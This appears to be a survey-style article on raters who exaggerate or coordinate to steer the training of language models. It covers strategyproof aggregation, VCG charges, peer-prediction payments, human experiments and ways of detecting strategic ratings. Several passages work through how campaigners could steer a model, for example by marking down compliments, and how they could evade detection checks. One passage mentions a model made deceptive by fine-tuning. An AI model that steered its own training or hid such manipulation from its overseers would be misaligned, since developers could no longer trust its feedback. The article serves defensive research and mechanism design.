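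The paper proves that a strategyproof training method, meaning one that gives raters no incentive to lie, can't in general find the best model. With k raters, any such method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare in the worst case, however much data it has. That limit is 20% for five raters and 1% for a hundred.

The proof relies on the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, under which any strategyproof voting rule is a dictatorship when three or more candidates could win. The paper turns an election into a training problem by treating each candidate as a possible answer. A rater gets a reward of 1 from their favourite answer, almost 1 from their second choice and almost nothing from the rest. A strategyproof training method would then also be a strategyproof voting rule, so it would have to follow one rater and ignore everyone else.

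Suppose the method follows the first of five raters, who ranks answer A first and B second. The other four rank B first and A last. The method picks A, which gives the group a total reward of about 1, although B would give it almost 5.

Choosing the dictator by lottery doesn't help. Suppose each of the five has a different favourite but all share the same second choice. The lottery picks somebody's favourite, for a total of about 1, whereas the shared second choice would have given almost 5. Allan Gibbard later proved that a strategyproof lottery can only mix dictatorships with rules that always choose between two fixed options. When there are many possible answers, those two will seldom include the compromise.

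To find the compromise, the developer has to learn that raters like it almost as much as their favourites. But a rater who admits this makes the compromise more likely to beat their favourite, so they do better by calling it worthless. The developer can remove that incentive with a method that ignores raters' feedback on their second choices, but then the developer can't find the compromise.

The result is less bleak when all the raters want nearly the same model, because following any one of them then serves the rest well. A method can also do better when raters' preferences have a simpler structure, as they do when the raters are choosing a single number and the method can take the median.

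### A median of learned weights

The paper's own method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, uses such a structure. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes a rater's choices most probable. The method has five steps:

1. Estimate each rater's weights separately, from that rater's choices alone.
2. Around each estimate, mark out the range of weights that the data can't rule out. The range narrows as the rater makes more comparisons.
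3. Take the median weight for each feature across raters. Repeat this for every combination of plausible weights, which gives a set of plausible medians.
4. Score each possible model by the reward it would earn under the least favourable medians in that set. This is the pessimistic part.
5. Choose the model with the highest score.

Suppose five raters' weights on unearned praise are −1, 0.5, 1, 1 and 2. The mean is 0.7 and the median is 1, so using either would train the model to give unearned praise. If the rater at −1 labels as if their weight were −10, the mean falls to −1.1 and using it would train the model against unearned praise, but the median stays at 1.

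A median for each feature isn't enough by itself, because a rater might accept a loss on one feature for a gain on another. The paper rules this out by assuming that the model can vary every feature independently within fixed limits. The best model then has as much as possible of each feature with a positive median weight and as little as possible of each with a negative one. Only the sign of the median matters, so with plenty of data and an odd number of raters the method amounts to a majority vote on each feature. A rater gains nothing by exaggerating, because on each feature they either already get the result they want or are outvoted however extreme their ratings are.

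With limited data the guarantee is only approximate, because estimation errors can flip the sign of a weight near zero. The most a rater can gain by lying shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons they make, so four times as many comparisons halve it. The comparisons also have to cover every kind of behaviour the model might learn, because a liar could push the model away from the best behaviour. Training on honest data needs good coverage only of the best model's behaviour.

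Exaggeration harms this method less than other lies do. A rater who dislikes praise and always chooses the plainer answer makes the sign of their weight easier to estimate. The paper argues that such exaggeration can't make the outcome worse and may occasionally improve it.

The method needs a lot of data from each person. The bound on lost welfare has one term that shrinks as the developer adds raters and another that grows. To keep the second term constant while doubling the number of raters, the developer needs four times as many comparisons from each rater, or eight times as many in total. An annotator who works for months might supply enough, but a user who gives feedback twice a year won't.

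The assumptions are also hard to meet. In an answer of fixed length, more caveats leave less room for examples, so the model can't vary the two independently. A fixed weight on warmth also can't represent a rater who wants a moderate amount, because it makes more warmth always better or always worse. The developer could add a feature for how close an answer is to moderate warmth, but that feature would not be independent of warmth.

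The claim that the method approaches the best possible model as raters and data increase has a further problem. The proof requires the median weight to approach the mean weight in a large group, which happens if opinions are spread symmetrically, but not in general. If 70% of raters give praise a weight of 1 and 30% give it −5, the median is 1 and the mean is −0.8, and adding raters won't close the gap. The method would keep training the model to praise people, although the minority loses more in total than the majority gains. The paper has no experiments to show how much this matters with real raters.

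### Counting only the direction of a preference

A successor from August 2026, *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues), treats a deployed model as making a long series of choices between two options. One of its methods explicitly discards the strength of preferences by counting each person's reported preferences only as a vote for one option or the other in each choice. A person who slightly prefers the plain answer has the same vote as one who detests the flattering answer, so neither gains by overstating the preference.

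This is compatible with the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem because each vote has only two options and the benefits of separate choices add up. A language model can write far more than two answers to a prompt. Wojtowicz and colleagues also assume they already have each person's preferences, and do not address how to estimate them from noisy ratings.

A developer could still borrow the idea for a few disputed traits. It could give each regular annotator enough pairs of answers that differ only in, say, flattery, and record one vote per annotator for the version they chose more often. Someone who sincerely prefers the plain version in 60% of pairs would gain nothing by choosing it in all of them. But the developer would learn nothing from those votes about when flattery is welcome.

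Wojtowicz and colleagues also describe how every strategyproof method in effect gives each participant their favourite model from a menu that depends only on what the others report. Lying can't change the menu, so it can't get a participant a better model. Payments extend this idea by putting a price on each model.

### Charging people for what others lose

Under a Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) rule, each participant pays for the loss their report imposes on everyone else. Suppose two groups, A and B, share a model, and a developer can train it to follow one of three policies. Each group reports how much money each policy is worth to it, and the developer picks the policy with the highest total reported value.

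| Policy | Worth to A | Worth to B | Total | Charge to A | A's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 0 | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Second | 6 | 5 | 11 | 2 | 4 |
| Third | 0 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |

If both groups are honest, the developer picks the second policy. Without A, it would have picked the third, which is worth 7 to B. B gets only 5 from the second, so A pays the difference of 2 and nets 4.

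Now suppose A says that the first policy is worth 12. The totals become 12, 11 and 7, so the developer picks the first policy. B gets nothing from it, so A pays 7. The policy is worth only 10 to A, so A nets 3 instead of the 4 it would get by reporting sincerely. Without charges, inflating its report would have raised A's benefit from 6 to 10.

The rule works because A's net gain always equals the true total for A and an honest B, minus 7. A can't affect the 7, which depends only on B's report, so A does best when the total is as high as possible, which is also what the developer wants.

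But the rule protects only against people who lie separately, so an organised campaign of raters could exploit it. Suppose A consists of two equal halves that report and pay for themselves, each valuing the three policies at 5, 3 and 0. If everyone is honest, the developer picks the second policy, neither half pays anything, and each nets 3. If only one half claims that the first policy is worth 7, it gets that policy but pays 3 and nets 2. If both halves make that claim, each pays 1 and nets 4, because each half's lie makes the loss that the other causes look smaller.

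### Charges for fine-tuning

*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies such charges when a company fine-tunes one model for several groups, such as hospitals with different specialities. Each group reports its size and a reward model that represents its preferences. The company then looks for the model that maximises the groups' total reward, weighted by group size, minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

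They first show that groups would lie if the company charged nothing. A group that likes some answers more than others but sees some value in all of them can gain by understating the value of its least favourite answer, whatever the other groups report. This is like a rater entering 0 for an answer that deserves a 7. A group that already values its least favourite answer at zero can usually gain from other lies.

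Ordinary VCG charges don't account for the drift penalty, so Sun and colleagues include it when they calculate how much worse off each group makes the others. Every group then does best by reporting its preferences and size honestly, and no honest group pays more than the model is worth to it. For the usual kinds of penalty, the company can change the charge only by adding or subtracting an amount that doesn't depend on the group's own report.

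Real reward models contain errors, which leave some room for people to gain by lying. If the error is at most ε on every answer, a group of w people can gain at most 2wε by misreporting its preferences. For example, if rewards run from 0 to 1 and errors are at most 0.02, a group of five could gain at most 0.2.

Calculating the charges takes a lot of computation because the company has to know what it would have trained without each group. Ten groups would require ten extra training runs. The company could instead look for the best alternative among versions of the model saved during the main run. This requires no extra training but weakens the guarantee of honesty, since a group's report affects which versions exist. The company could also stop the extra runs early, which preserves the guarantee but can produce negative charges, meaning the company pays a group.

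Sun and colleagues tested the scheme on Llama 2 7B, a small open model. In one task, a group that wanted harmless answers shared the model with a group that wanted funny ones. In the other, the groups disagreed over whether summaries should above all be good or faithful to the original. To reduce training, the researchers trained a separate model on each reward, blended these models and chose from the blends. The first group could lie by exaggerating its size or by marking down whatever the other group liked. Both lies produced a model the group preferred, but they raised its charge by more than the benefit, so honesty left it best off in every case. Because the groups were simulated, the test confirms that lying would benefit a group if there were no charges, but doesn't show how people would respond to them.

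Participants can also receive money instead of paying it. Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, consider an electricity company that wants households to shift their heating or laundry to other times. The company asks each household to compare pairs of schedules and infers the household's costs from its choices. It then pays each household the amount its flexibility saves the others. As with the pessimistic median, quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the limit on what a household can gain by lying. Landolt and colleagues tested the method only in a simulation of an electricity market.

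### Paying raters in influence

Hao and Duan avoid money altogether because they think it would make billing too complicated. In the scheme that Hao and Duan (2024) describe in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, raters earn influence by being accurate. They compare pairs of answers in rounds, and for each pair they report a probability that the first answer is better. The developer takes a weighted average of the reports and trains the model on it. Later it learns from customers' experience which answer they actually preferred, and updates each rater's weight:

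new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error)

The error is the gap between the reported probability and the outcome, which is 1 if customers preferred the first answer and 0 if they preferred the second. The constant α sets how quickly the weights of inaccurate raters fall.

A rater who believes there is a 70% chance that customers will prefer the first answer expects a squared error of 0.21 if they report 70%, and 0.30 if they report 100%. The recommended α for five raters and a hundred rounds is about 0.12. With that α, if every comparison were like this one, an honest rater could expect to finish with about three times the weight of one who always reported 100%.

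The exact formula for weighting raters matters. Hedge, a standard machine-learning method, also reduces the weight of inaccurate raters, but exponentially. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) proves that this method rewards exaggeration. With a learning rate of 1, the rater who believes 70% would maximise their expected weight by reporting about 81%. The paper also proves that another common approach, which estimates both the right answers and each rater's reliability from the ratings, rewards raters for copying the majority.

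Their own scheme makes honesty the best strategy only if raters want weight for its own sake. Under that assumption, even taking the median fails to keep raters honest, because they try to match the median instead of moving it closer to their own view. But a rater who wants a less flattering model cares about weight only as a way to get one. Such a rater could report honestly on 19 comparisons in a round and exaggerate on the one that involves flattery, claiming 100% instead of 70%. They would lose about 0.05% of their weight each round, or roughly 5% over a hundred rounds. If they had a fifth of the total weight, the exaggeration would move the result of that comparison by six percentage points each time.

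The scheme also changes the question raters answer, because to keep their influence they have to predict what customers will like, whatever they think of it themselves. If customers choose the flattering answer 60% of the time, a rater who thinks it is worse and gives it a 10% chance will have an average squared error of 0.49, while one who reports 60% will have an error of 0.24. A developer that used the scheme to reduce flattery would be taking weight away from the raters most likely to object to flattery.

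The 2026 version avoids this by using tasks with a factual answer that can be checked, such as whether a road was congested or a radio channel was busy. Even if the check is wrong up to 5% of the time, a rater's best report will be within five percentage points of their true belief. Hao and Duan say that this kind of check isn't available for ordinary crowdsourcing, such as tasks on Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

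In simulations with five workers, the most accurate one held over 90% of the weight after 500 rounds. Hao and Duan also fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to identify busy radio channels, using reports based on real radio measurements. Their scheme performed better than the alternatives, including the median. Giving one worker nearly all the influence makes sense when there is a correct answer, but in a dispute over tone it would come close to letting one rater dictate the model's behaviour.

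*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) discusses such methods alongside an older family of payments that don't require knowing the right answer, because they depend on how a rater's reports relate to other people's.

### Could a developer use any of this?

Charges are most practical when a few organisations share a custom model, as in the case Sun and colleagues describe. The organisations already pay for the service, they can put a price on what they want from it, and a handful of extra training runs might be affordable. A pool of a thousand annotators would need a thousand extra runs, and removing one person's ratings would change the model so little that random variation between runs could hide the difference.

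Annotators expect to be paid, not charged, so a developer can give everyone a fixed bonus and subtract the charge from it. In the example with two groups, if A received a bonus of 7, it would keep 5 after an honest report and nothing after an inflated one, and honesty would still be its best choice. The bonus must cover the largest possible charge, which could make it expensive.

An annotator's opinion is harder to express in money. The rule compares what each participant would pay for one model over another, which a score from 0 to 10 doesn't measure. Many annotators would pay nothing for a less flattering model that they may never use, and those who would pay a lot may just be richer than the others.

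Users are neither paid nor charged for pressing a thumbs-down button, and most would probably stop pressing it if they were charged. A developer could instead vary how much each user's ratings count, but it would need some other way to judge whose ratings deserve more weight.

A rater who acts on conscience may also be willing to pay. The stakes in the ultimatum games were too small to show how large a charge people would accept, but even a large charge might not deter such a rater. Suppose group A thinks the first policy would also bring benefits worth 4 to users who never rate anything, and cares about those users as much as about itself. Group A would report that the policy is worth 14, and the developer would choose that policy and charge A 7. By A's own estimate, it would gain 7 after the charge, compared with 4 from the second policy.

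The first policy is the best of the three if A is right about those users. If A is wrong, the developer has trained a worse model and A has willingly paid for it. The charge is the same either way, because it covers only the losses of people who submitted a report. Whether the 14 is an exaggeration depends on whether the developer asked what the policy was worth to A or to everyone.

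## Paying raters by comparison with their peers

A developer can't pay raters for correct answers when nobody knows the correct answer, as is usual with questions of tone. Peer prediction instead pays raters by comparing their reports with other raters' reports. Unlike charging raters for the losses they impose on others, this requires no extra training runs, and raters don't have to put a price on the model they want.

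### From matching to prediction

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) introduced the method in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, with product reviews as their main example. They show why simply paying reviewers for matching each other fails. Suppose a product is equally likely to be of high or low quality, and people have a good experience with 85% of high-quality products and 45% of low-quality ones. A reviewer who has a bad experience should lower their opinion of the product, but the next person still has a 54% chance of a good experience. A reviewer paid for matching should therefore report "good".

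Miller and colleagues instead turn each report into a forecast of what another reviewer will say. The forecast gives a 54% chance that the other reviewer says "good" if the first reports a bad experience, and 71% if the first reports a good one. The first reviewer's score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the other person's actual report. Someone who had a bad experience therefore has a higher expected score if they report it (−0.69) than if they say "good" (−0.75). Reviewers don't have to do this arithmetic themselves, but they have to trust whoever does it.

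Honesty is the best choice only if the other reviewers are honest too. If all reviewers say "good" whatever happened, each scores −0.34, while honest reviewers average about −0.63. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) describes strategies that reveal nothing but pay better than honesty as a serious weakness of the method. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) gives them as one of two main reasons organisations seldom use peer prediction. The other is that the organiser must know the probabilities in advance.

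In *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, Prelec (2004) found a way to get those probabilities from the respondents. Each person gives their own answer and predicts how others will answer. The method rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. Suppose 30% of raters call a flattering reply bad, but raters had predicted 20%. If each answer's score is the natural logarithm of its actual share divided by its predicted share, "bad" scores 0.41 and "good" scores −0.13.

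The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about everyone else's. Someone who dislikes the reply will usually expect "bad" to be more common than other raters predict. This holds even if they think they are in the minority, which matters for a rater who objects to flattery that most people enjoy. The drawback is that raters have to answer two questions about every reply.

### Subtracting the agreement that means nothing

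If each rater judges many responses, the developer can do without the predictions. One rule compares a rater with a peer and pays

score = agreement on the same response − agreement on different responses

Suppose good and bad responses are equally common, and each rater independently judges 80% of them correctly. Two sincere raters agree on 68% of the responses they both judge, because both are right on 64% and both are wrong on 4%. One rater's verdict on one response matches the other's verdict on an unrelated response half the time. The table shows what three raters would score against a sincere peer.

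| Rater | Agreement on the same response | Agreement on different responses | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Always says "good" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Marks down half of the responses they think good | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.09 |

The subtraction also makes it pointless for all raters to say "good" every time. They would agree on every shared response but just as often on unrelated ones, so they would all score 0.

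*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* extends this to scales with more than two answers. Two scores count as agreeing if raters give that pair to the same response more often than they would by chance, so a 7 and an 8 might count as agreement. This is a weakness for a developer worried about exaggeration, because a rater who thinks a response deserves an 8 loses nothing by giving it a 10 if both count as agreeing with the same scores from other raters. The rule would still usually penalise a rater who gave a 0 instead of a 7.

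### The price of steering

At $1 a point, sincere raters earn 18 cents a task on average, and a rater who marks down half of the responses they like earns 9 cents. Steering the model therefore costs that rater 9 cents a task, or 36 cents per false rating, since they give a false rating on only a quarter of the tasks. A rater who cares only about flattery would lose less than 2 cents a task if they misreported on one task in twenty.

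Anyone who values the influence more than this will still steer. The theorems don't cover such people, because they assume that raters care only about what they earn. Miller and colleagues, for example, assume that raters maximise their expected wealth. Ghosh, Ligett and colleagues (2018) point out in *Buying Private Data without Verification* that in this literature "agents derive utility only from the payment they receive from the mechanism". Their own model adds people who also care about the result, though only because it might reveal something private about them. The analyst adds noise to the published statistic and to the payments, so that no single answer affects either very much, and a modest payment can then outweigh the concern about privacy. A developer could similarly make a modest payment more effective by limiting how much one rater can change the model.

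*Peer-Prediction in the Presence of Outcome Dependent Lying Incentives* (Goel, Filos-Ratsikas and Faltings, 2020) contains the closest model to strategic feedback. Customers report whether a web service was slow, and each receives a refund of R multiplied by the share of customers who say it was. Without further payments, every customer does best by saying it was slow. But a false report raises the customer's own refund by only R/n, where n is the number of reports. Goel and colleagues prove that honesty becomes an equilibrium if customers are also paid by comparison with their peers and those payments are scaled above R/(n × δ), where δ measures how strongly a customer's own experience predicts what others experienced.

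The payment needed per person therefore shrinks as the pool grows. Suppose a rater would pay $1,000 to move the approval rate for flattering answers from 100% to 0%, and values smaller changes in proportion. If the developer collects 1,000 ratings of such answers, one false rating is worth $1 to this rater, and a penalty of 36 cents won't deter them. With 10,000 ratings, a false rating is worth only 10 cents, so the same penalty is enough to deter them.

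But R is a refund to one customer, whereas a well-intentioned rater counts the benefit to everyone who uses the model. If the number of users grows as fast as the number of ratings, the value of a false rating to this rater may not shrink.

Goel and colleagues also find that lying can remain a profitable equilibrium. If everyone reports that the service was slow, everyone gets the full refund, and the platform can't make honesty pay better without spending more than those refunds would cost. Lying becomes unstable if customers believe that some others, however few, are honest and the payments are large enough. This works because the rule pays more for agreement on rarer answers.

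Suppose a rater who gives the same answer as a peer earns one point divided by that answer's share of all ratings. Raters are 80% accurate, as before, but only 10% are honest and the rest call every response bad, so 5% of ratings are "good". A rater who likes a response has a 6.8% chance of being matched with a peer who called it good, so saying "good" earns 0.068/0.05, or 1.36 points on average. Saying "bad" earns 0.98. Honesty therefore earns 0.38 points more, compared with 0.72 if everyone were honest, so the developer would have to pay about twice as much per point to give raters the same incentive to be honest.

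Goel and colleagues assume that all raters want to lie in the same direction, and leave opposing interests to future work. A developer would face opposing interests, because some raters want the AI model to flatter less and others want it to be warmer.

The assumption that participants care only about their scores may be easier to meet when the participants are AI models and the score is their training reward. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) uses peer prediction this way, to train models rather than to pay human raters. A small model predicts one model's answer with and without seeing a second model's answer, and the second model earns a higher score the more its answer improves the prediction. In one test, training on these scores restored most of the truthfulness that a model with 8 billion parameters had lost in earlier fine-tuning that made it deceptive,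 although the predicting model had only 0.135 billion parameters.

### Raters who share a cause

The discussion so far assumes that the steering rater's peers are sincere, so the rater loses money by disagreeing with them. But raters who want the same change and mark down the same visible feature will agree with each other and earn money for it under the rule.

Suppose one response in five opens with a compliment, and these responses are as good as the others. Two campaigners mark down every response that opens with a compliment and rate the rest sincerely. They agree on 74% of shared responses and 52% of unrelated ones, so each scores 0.22, compared with 0.18 for two sincere raters. They can do this without knowing each other or communicating, because each can see which responses open with a compliment.

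Once campaigners make up more than about 31% of a rater's possible peers, a rater who likes a response containing a compliment earns more by marking it down than by approving it. Raters who have no opinion about flattery and only want to be paid would then have a reason to join the campaign.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) show in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that peer prediction can't avoid this problem when raters can coordinate on something easy to observe, such as a label or a picture. They consider having trusted evaluators check a few of the ratings, as when teaching assistants regrade some of the work that students have graded. A simpler scheme that pays raters only by comparison with the trusted evaluations gives stronger incentives, with fewer checks, than many peer-prediction rules do.

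A trusted evaluator can check whether a student's proof is correct, but deciding whether a compliment is a fault depends on the evaluator's taste. In a dispute over flattery, the developer would therefore be paying raters to share that taste. This may be acceptable if the developer has already settled on a policy, but then it isn't using the ratings to decide what the policy should be.

### Comparisons and rankings

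The rule with 80% accurate raters relies on every task being alike before anyone looks at it. Pairwise choices don't meet this condition, because a rater who prefers A to B and B to C will probably prefer A to C. *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) bases a payment rule on this connection between choices.

Suppose a rater chooses A over B. The developer picks a third answer, C, and finds one peer who compared C with B and another who compared C with A. If A is better than B, then C is more likely to beat B than to beat A. The rater therefore gains a point if the first peer chose C over B and loses a point if that peer chose B. The rater also gains a point if the second peer chose A over C and loses one if that peer chose C. The total is 2, 0 or −2. If the rater had chosen B over A, the signs would be reversed.

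Chen, Feng and Yu prove that honesty is an equilibrium if preferences satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. This means that if most people would choose A over B and most would choose B over C, the majority for A over C is larger than either of those majorities. The Bradley-Terry model satisfies this condition. For example, if 60% of choices favour A over B and 70% favour B over C, the model predicts that about 78% will favour A over C.

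Groups with different tastes can violate the assumption. Suppose a third of raters rank the answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B and two thirds prefer B to C, but only one third prefer A to C. Real preferences usually fit the assumption better than this. Chen, Feng and Yu tested their rule on people's rankings of sushi and on listening data from the music service Last.fm. Neither dataset fitted the assumption perfectly, but the rule still gave people more incentive to answer honestly than falsely.

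They also prove that no other equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy pays better than honesty. But in their model, a strategy can depend only on a rater's opinion of the two answers, not on visible features such as a compliment. If everyone chose the plainer answer, their choices would be perfectly consistent, and they would earn 0.67 points on average when plainness varies at random. Sincere raters whose choices match the true order about 80% of the time would earn about 0.24.

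A newer rule, proposed in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), has raters rank answers and pays each rater according to how many pairs they put in the same order as one randomly chosen peer. Plain agreement works here because, before reading the answers, a rater has no reason to expect peers to put one above another. After reading them, the rater should expect each comparison to match a peer's more often than not. Raters can differ in accuracy, but they must all be judging the same underlying order.

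This rule lowers a rater's expected pay for burying a rival answer. In the earlier example, three raters ranked four medical answers A, B, C, D. The other two favored B, A, C, D, but one of them moved A to the bottom. If complete agreement pays $1, that rater would expect 88 cents for an honest ranking and 54 cents for burying A.

But the same rater could earn 96 cents by putting A first, as the majority does. The raters who favour B have settled tastes that differ from the majority's and know they are outnumbered, which breaks the assumption of a shared order. They would then earn more by concealing a sincere minority opinion. The rule is also vulnerable to campaigners, because honesty is guaranteed to pay best overall only if raters can't coordinate on anything external that distinguishes the answers.

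### Bonuses and unlucky raters

Most of these theorems concern average pay, but developers often pay a bonus to everyone whose score passes a threshold, which can make gambling attractive. Under a rule that pays more for agreement on rare answers, a rater who always gives the rarest answer will have a lower average score but a better chance of a very high one.

*Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stronger standard. When a rater's peers are honest, honesty must give the rater at least as good a chance of scoring above any given threshold as any other strategy. Honesty is then best for anyone who prefers a higher score to a lower one, including people who dislike risk.

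A developer can meet this standard by using each rater's score to set their chance of winning a fixed prize. In the example with 80% accurate raters, where scores can run from −1 to 1, a sincere rater's average score of 0.18 becomes a 59% chance of winning, and the steering rater's 0.09 becomes 54.5%. Because this lottery adds a lot of luck to raters' pay, Zhang and colleagues designed another rule for yes-or-no questions, called enforced agreement. The developer decides in advance how many "good" ratings each rater should have, and randomly flips any excess before counting agreements with a peer.

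If the developer requires half of the ratings to be "good", a rater who marks down half of the responses they like has too many "bad" ratings. The developer flips a third of those to "good", and the rater then agrees with a sincere peer at a rate of 0.56, compared with 0.68 for an honest rater. Steering now costs the rater 12 cents a task instead of 9, a modest improvement. The stronger standard still assumes that raters want only a better score.

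Even under a rule that rewards honesty on average, the steering rater can earn more than a sincere one by luck. With the rule that subtracts unrelated agreement, using one unrelated comparison per task, the chance of this is about 18% after each rater completes 100 tasks. After 1,000 tasks each, it is about 0.2%.

Burrell and Schoenebeck (2022) call the missing property measurement integrity, meaning that payments reliably reflect the quality of people's reports. In *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*, they tested existing rules on simulated students grading one another's work and on real peer-grading data. Most rules did poorly compared with simple baselines. The rules that measured quality best were also highly vulnerable to strategic reports, though adding a statistical model of the grading process sometimes improved both measurement and resistance to such reports. A developer who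 adopts a peer-prediction rule for its incentives therefore shouldn't assume that its scores also show which annotators to keep.

### Experiments with people

*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) describes the first controlled experiment on how people respond to these payments, and the results were discouraging. In the Halloween story used to explain the rules, each player secretly received either M&M's or gummy bears from a house and then told a clown which they got. One type of house gave out M&M's 20% of the time and the other type 70%. The clown paid players by comparing their claims. Almost 2,000 people took part online, most of them in groups of three or four that played together for 20 or 30 rounds.

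In one version, each player could expect to earn 91 cents a round if everybody was honest, and $1.50 if everybody always claimed M&M's. Players couldn't talk to each other, but they could see a summary of earlier claims. The share of groups in which everyone claimed M&M's rose from 8% to about 46%. Only about 5% of groups ended up with everyone honest. When the two sweets paid equally, 36% of groups settled on gummy bears, which were slightly more common.

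The researchers then tried payments that made it unprofitable, or no longer an equilibrium, for everyone to make the same claim. Players mostly stopped doing so, but none of these groups settled on honesty. When players instead received a flat 90 cents a round whatever they said, two thirds were honest throughout.

Some of that difference may have arisen because the people on flat pay played alone and saw nobody else's claims. The instructions also stressed that players could claim either sweet, and honesty took no effort. A rater has to read a response before judging it, and Gao, Mao and colleagues suggest that peer prediction may work better when honesty takes much more effort than acting strategically. The risk for a developer whose annotators already do careful work is that such payments can prompt them to look for strategies they would otherwise have ignored.

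Other experiments have been more encouraging. Gao, Mao and colleagues cite one in which psychologists admitted to more questionable research practices when the survey used Prelec's method. Burrell and Schoenebeck cite another in which students on an artificial intelligence course graded quizzes more accurately when they earned extra credit under the kind of rule that Goel and colleagues use. The participants in these two experiments had no obvious wish to change what happened to somebody else. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) reviews a 2020 forecasting trial, but it provides little evidence either way because every group did worse on average than random guessing.

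The most relevant test comes from a city in India, where people did care about the outcome. In *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information*, Hussam, Rigol and Roth (2020) asked 1,345 owners of very small businesses to rank neighbours, in groups of about five, on profits, income and assets. They told half the owners that their answers were only for research, and the rest that whoever their group ranked highest would have a better chance of winning a $100 grant. The rankings matched the truth 30% to 34% less closely when grants were at stake, because people favoured themselves, their relatives and their friends.

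Some groups also received payments under Witkowski and Parkes's version of Prelec's method. These payments made people's rankings of their neighbours considerably more accurate and reduced favouritism towards relatives and close friends, but did little to make people more accurate about themselves. Masetto and Ubfal (2023) reproduced the study's main findings and found one minor coding error that didn't change the conclusions.

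This shows that money can compete with a wish to influence the result, even when the wish is partly to help someone else. The payments were large for the participants. The researchers told them that honest people would earn an extra 100 rupees on average, about two thirds of a day's wage. The top-ranked person received only one extra ticket per question in a draw with about a hundred tickets. Participants didn't know the number of extra tickets, so helping a friend may have seemed worth more than it was.

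The researchers also didn't explain the payment formula, so the experiment mainly tested whether people would respond to a promise that honesty pays. Hussam and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour might change as participants learned how the payments worked. Each person also answered behind a privacy screen, so groups couldn't coordinate. But annotators who rate the same model for months have time to work out the formula, and they can all see the compliment at the top of a reply. If enough of them mark it down, a developer's promise that honesty pays best will be false.

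## Detecting strategic ratings in the data

A developer may want to know whether its raters exaggerate before it changes its rating scales or payments. A single score isn't enough to tell, so the checks compare a rater's scores with that rater's other scores, other people's scores, a known right answer, or what the rater says when the ratings won't be used for training.

### Scores at the ends of the scale

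The easiest check is to count how often each rater gives the lowest and highest scores, which the developer already has on record, and look for people who do so far more than others. Someone who gives every slightly flattering reply a 0 will stand out if such replies are common. So will someone who is harsh about everything, but the developer can rule that person out by checking whether the zeros fall only on flattering replies. A rater who sincerely thinks unearned praise ruins an answer is harder to separate from a strategic one, because both give zeros to the same replies. In pairwise data, the equivalent sign is a rater who always picks the plainer reply when most people pick it 60% of the time, which could also reflect either steering or a firm taste.

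Strategic raters can also avoid detection. *Catch Me if I Can* (Stelmakh, Shah and Singh, 2020) cites an experiment by Balietti and colleagues that detected strategic reviewing by comparing reviewers' scores with a truthful reference. But other research it cites suggests that reviewers may lower some scores and raise others so that the overall distribution stays the same. A rater could do this by swapping the scores that flattering replies deserved with the lower scores that poor, plain replies deserved.

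Public voting sites compare each person's votes with the crowd's. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes a check for a site where visitors vote on which of two models answered better. The check measures how unusual each vote is compared with past votes on the same pair of models, and combines these results as the user casts more votes. The site runs it at five randomly chosen points within a user's first 100 votes, so that users can't anticipate it. *SciArena* (2025) uses the same method for questions about scientific literature. *3D Arena* (2025), which covers AI-generated 3D models, flags users only if chance would produce such a large departure from the consensus less than once in 100,000 times. It flagged 31 of 8,096 accounts. Such a strict threshold avoids flagging people who occasionally disagree with the crowd, but it also misses anyone who votes strategically on one topic and normally on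 the rest.

### Known answers and repeated items

A developer can mix in tasks whose right answer it knows, such as a reply with an obvious factual error. Strategic raters can usually pass these, as they can pass calibration tasks, so failure suggests carelessness, though not conclusively. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that genuine annotators sometimes fail attention checks for innocuous reasons. A rater who gets the factual tasks right but gives extreme scores on one trait is more suspicious, but may be a conscientious person with a strong opinion.

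Repeating items costs slightly more. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend that repeats make up 5% to 8% of each person's items, with 15 to 20 repeats per person and at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. They estimate that a 5% rate would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. Repeats reveal a lot of instability in people's ratings. In PRISM, a public dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies, one person scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which a person's scores for identical content differed by at least 15 points out of 100, and attributed 25 of them to the person having no real opinion.

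Having raters score the same reply twice is more useful for ruling out steering than for detecting it. A rater who gives every flattering reply a 0 will do so again, and will look more reliable than a sincere rater who wavers between 6 and 8. Someone who gives a flattering reply a 0 one day and a 7 the next is probably inattentive. If a rater's scores for flattering replies all fall after a news story about flattery, repeats will reveal the change, but not whether the rater has started to steer or has learned to notice flattery.

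### Telling raters which ratings count

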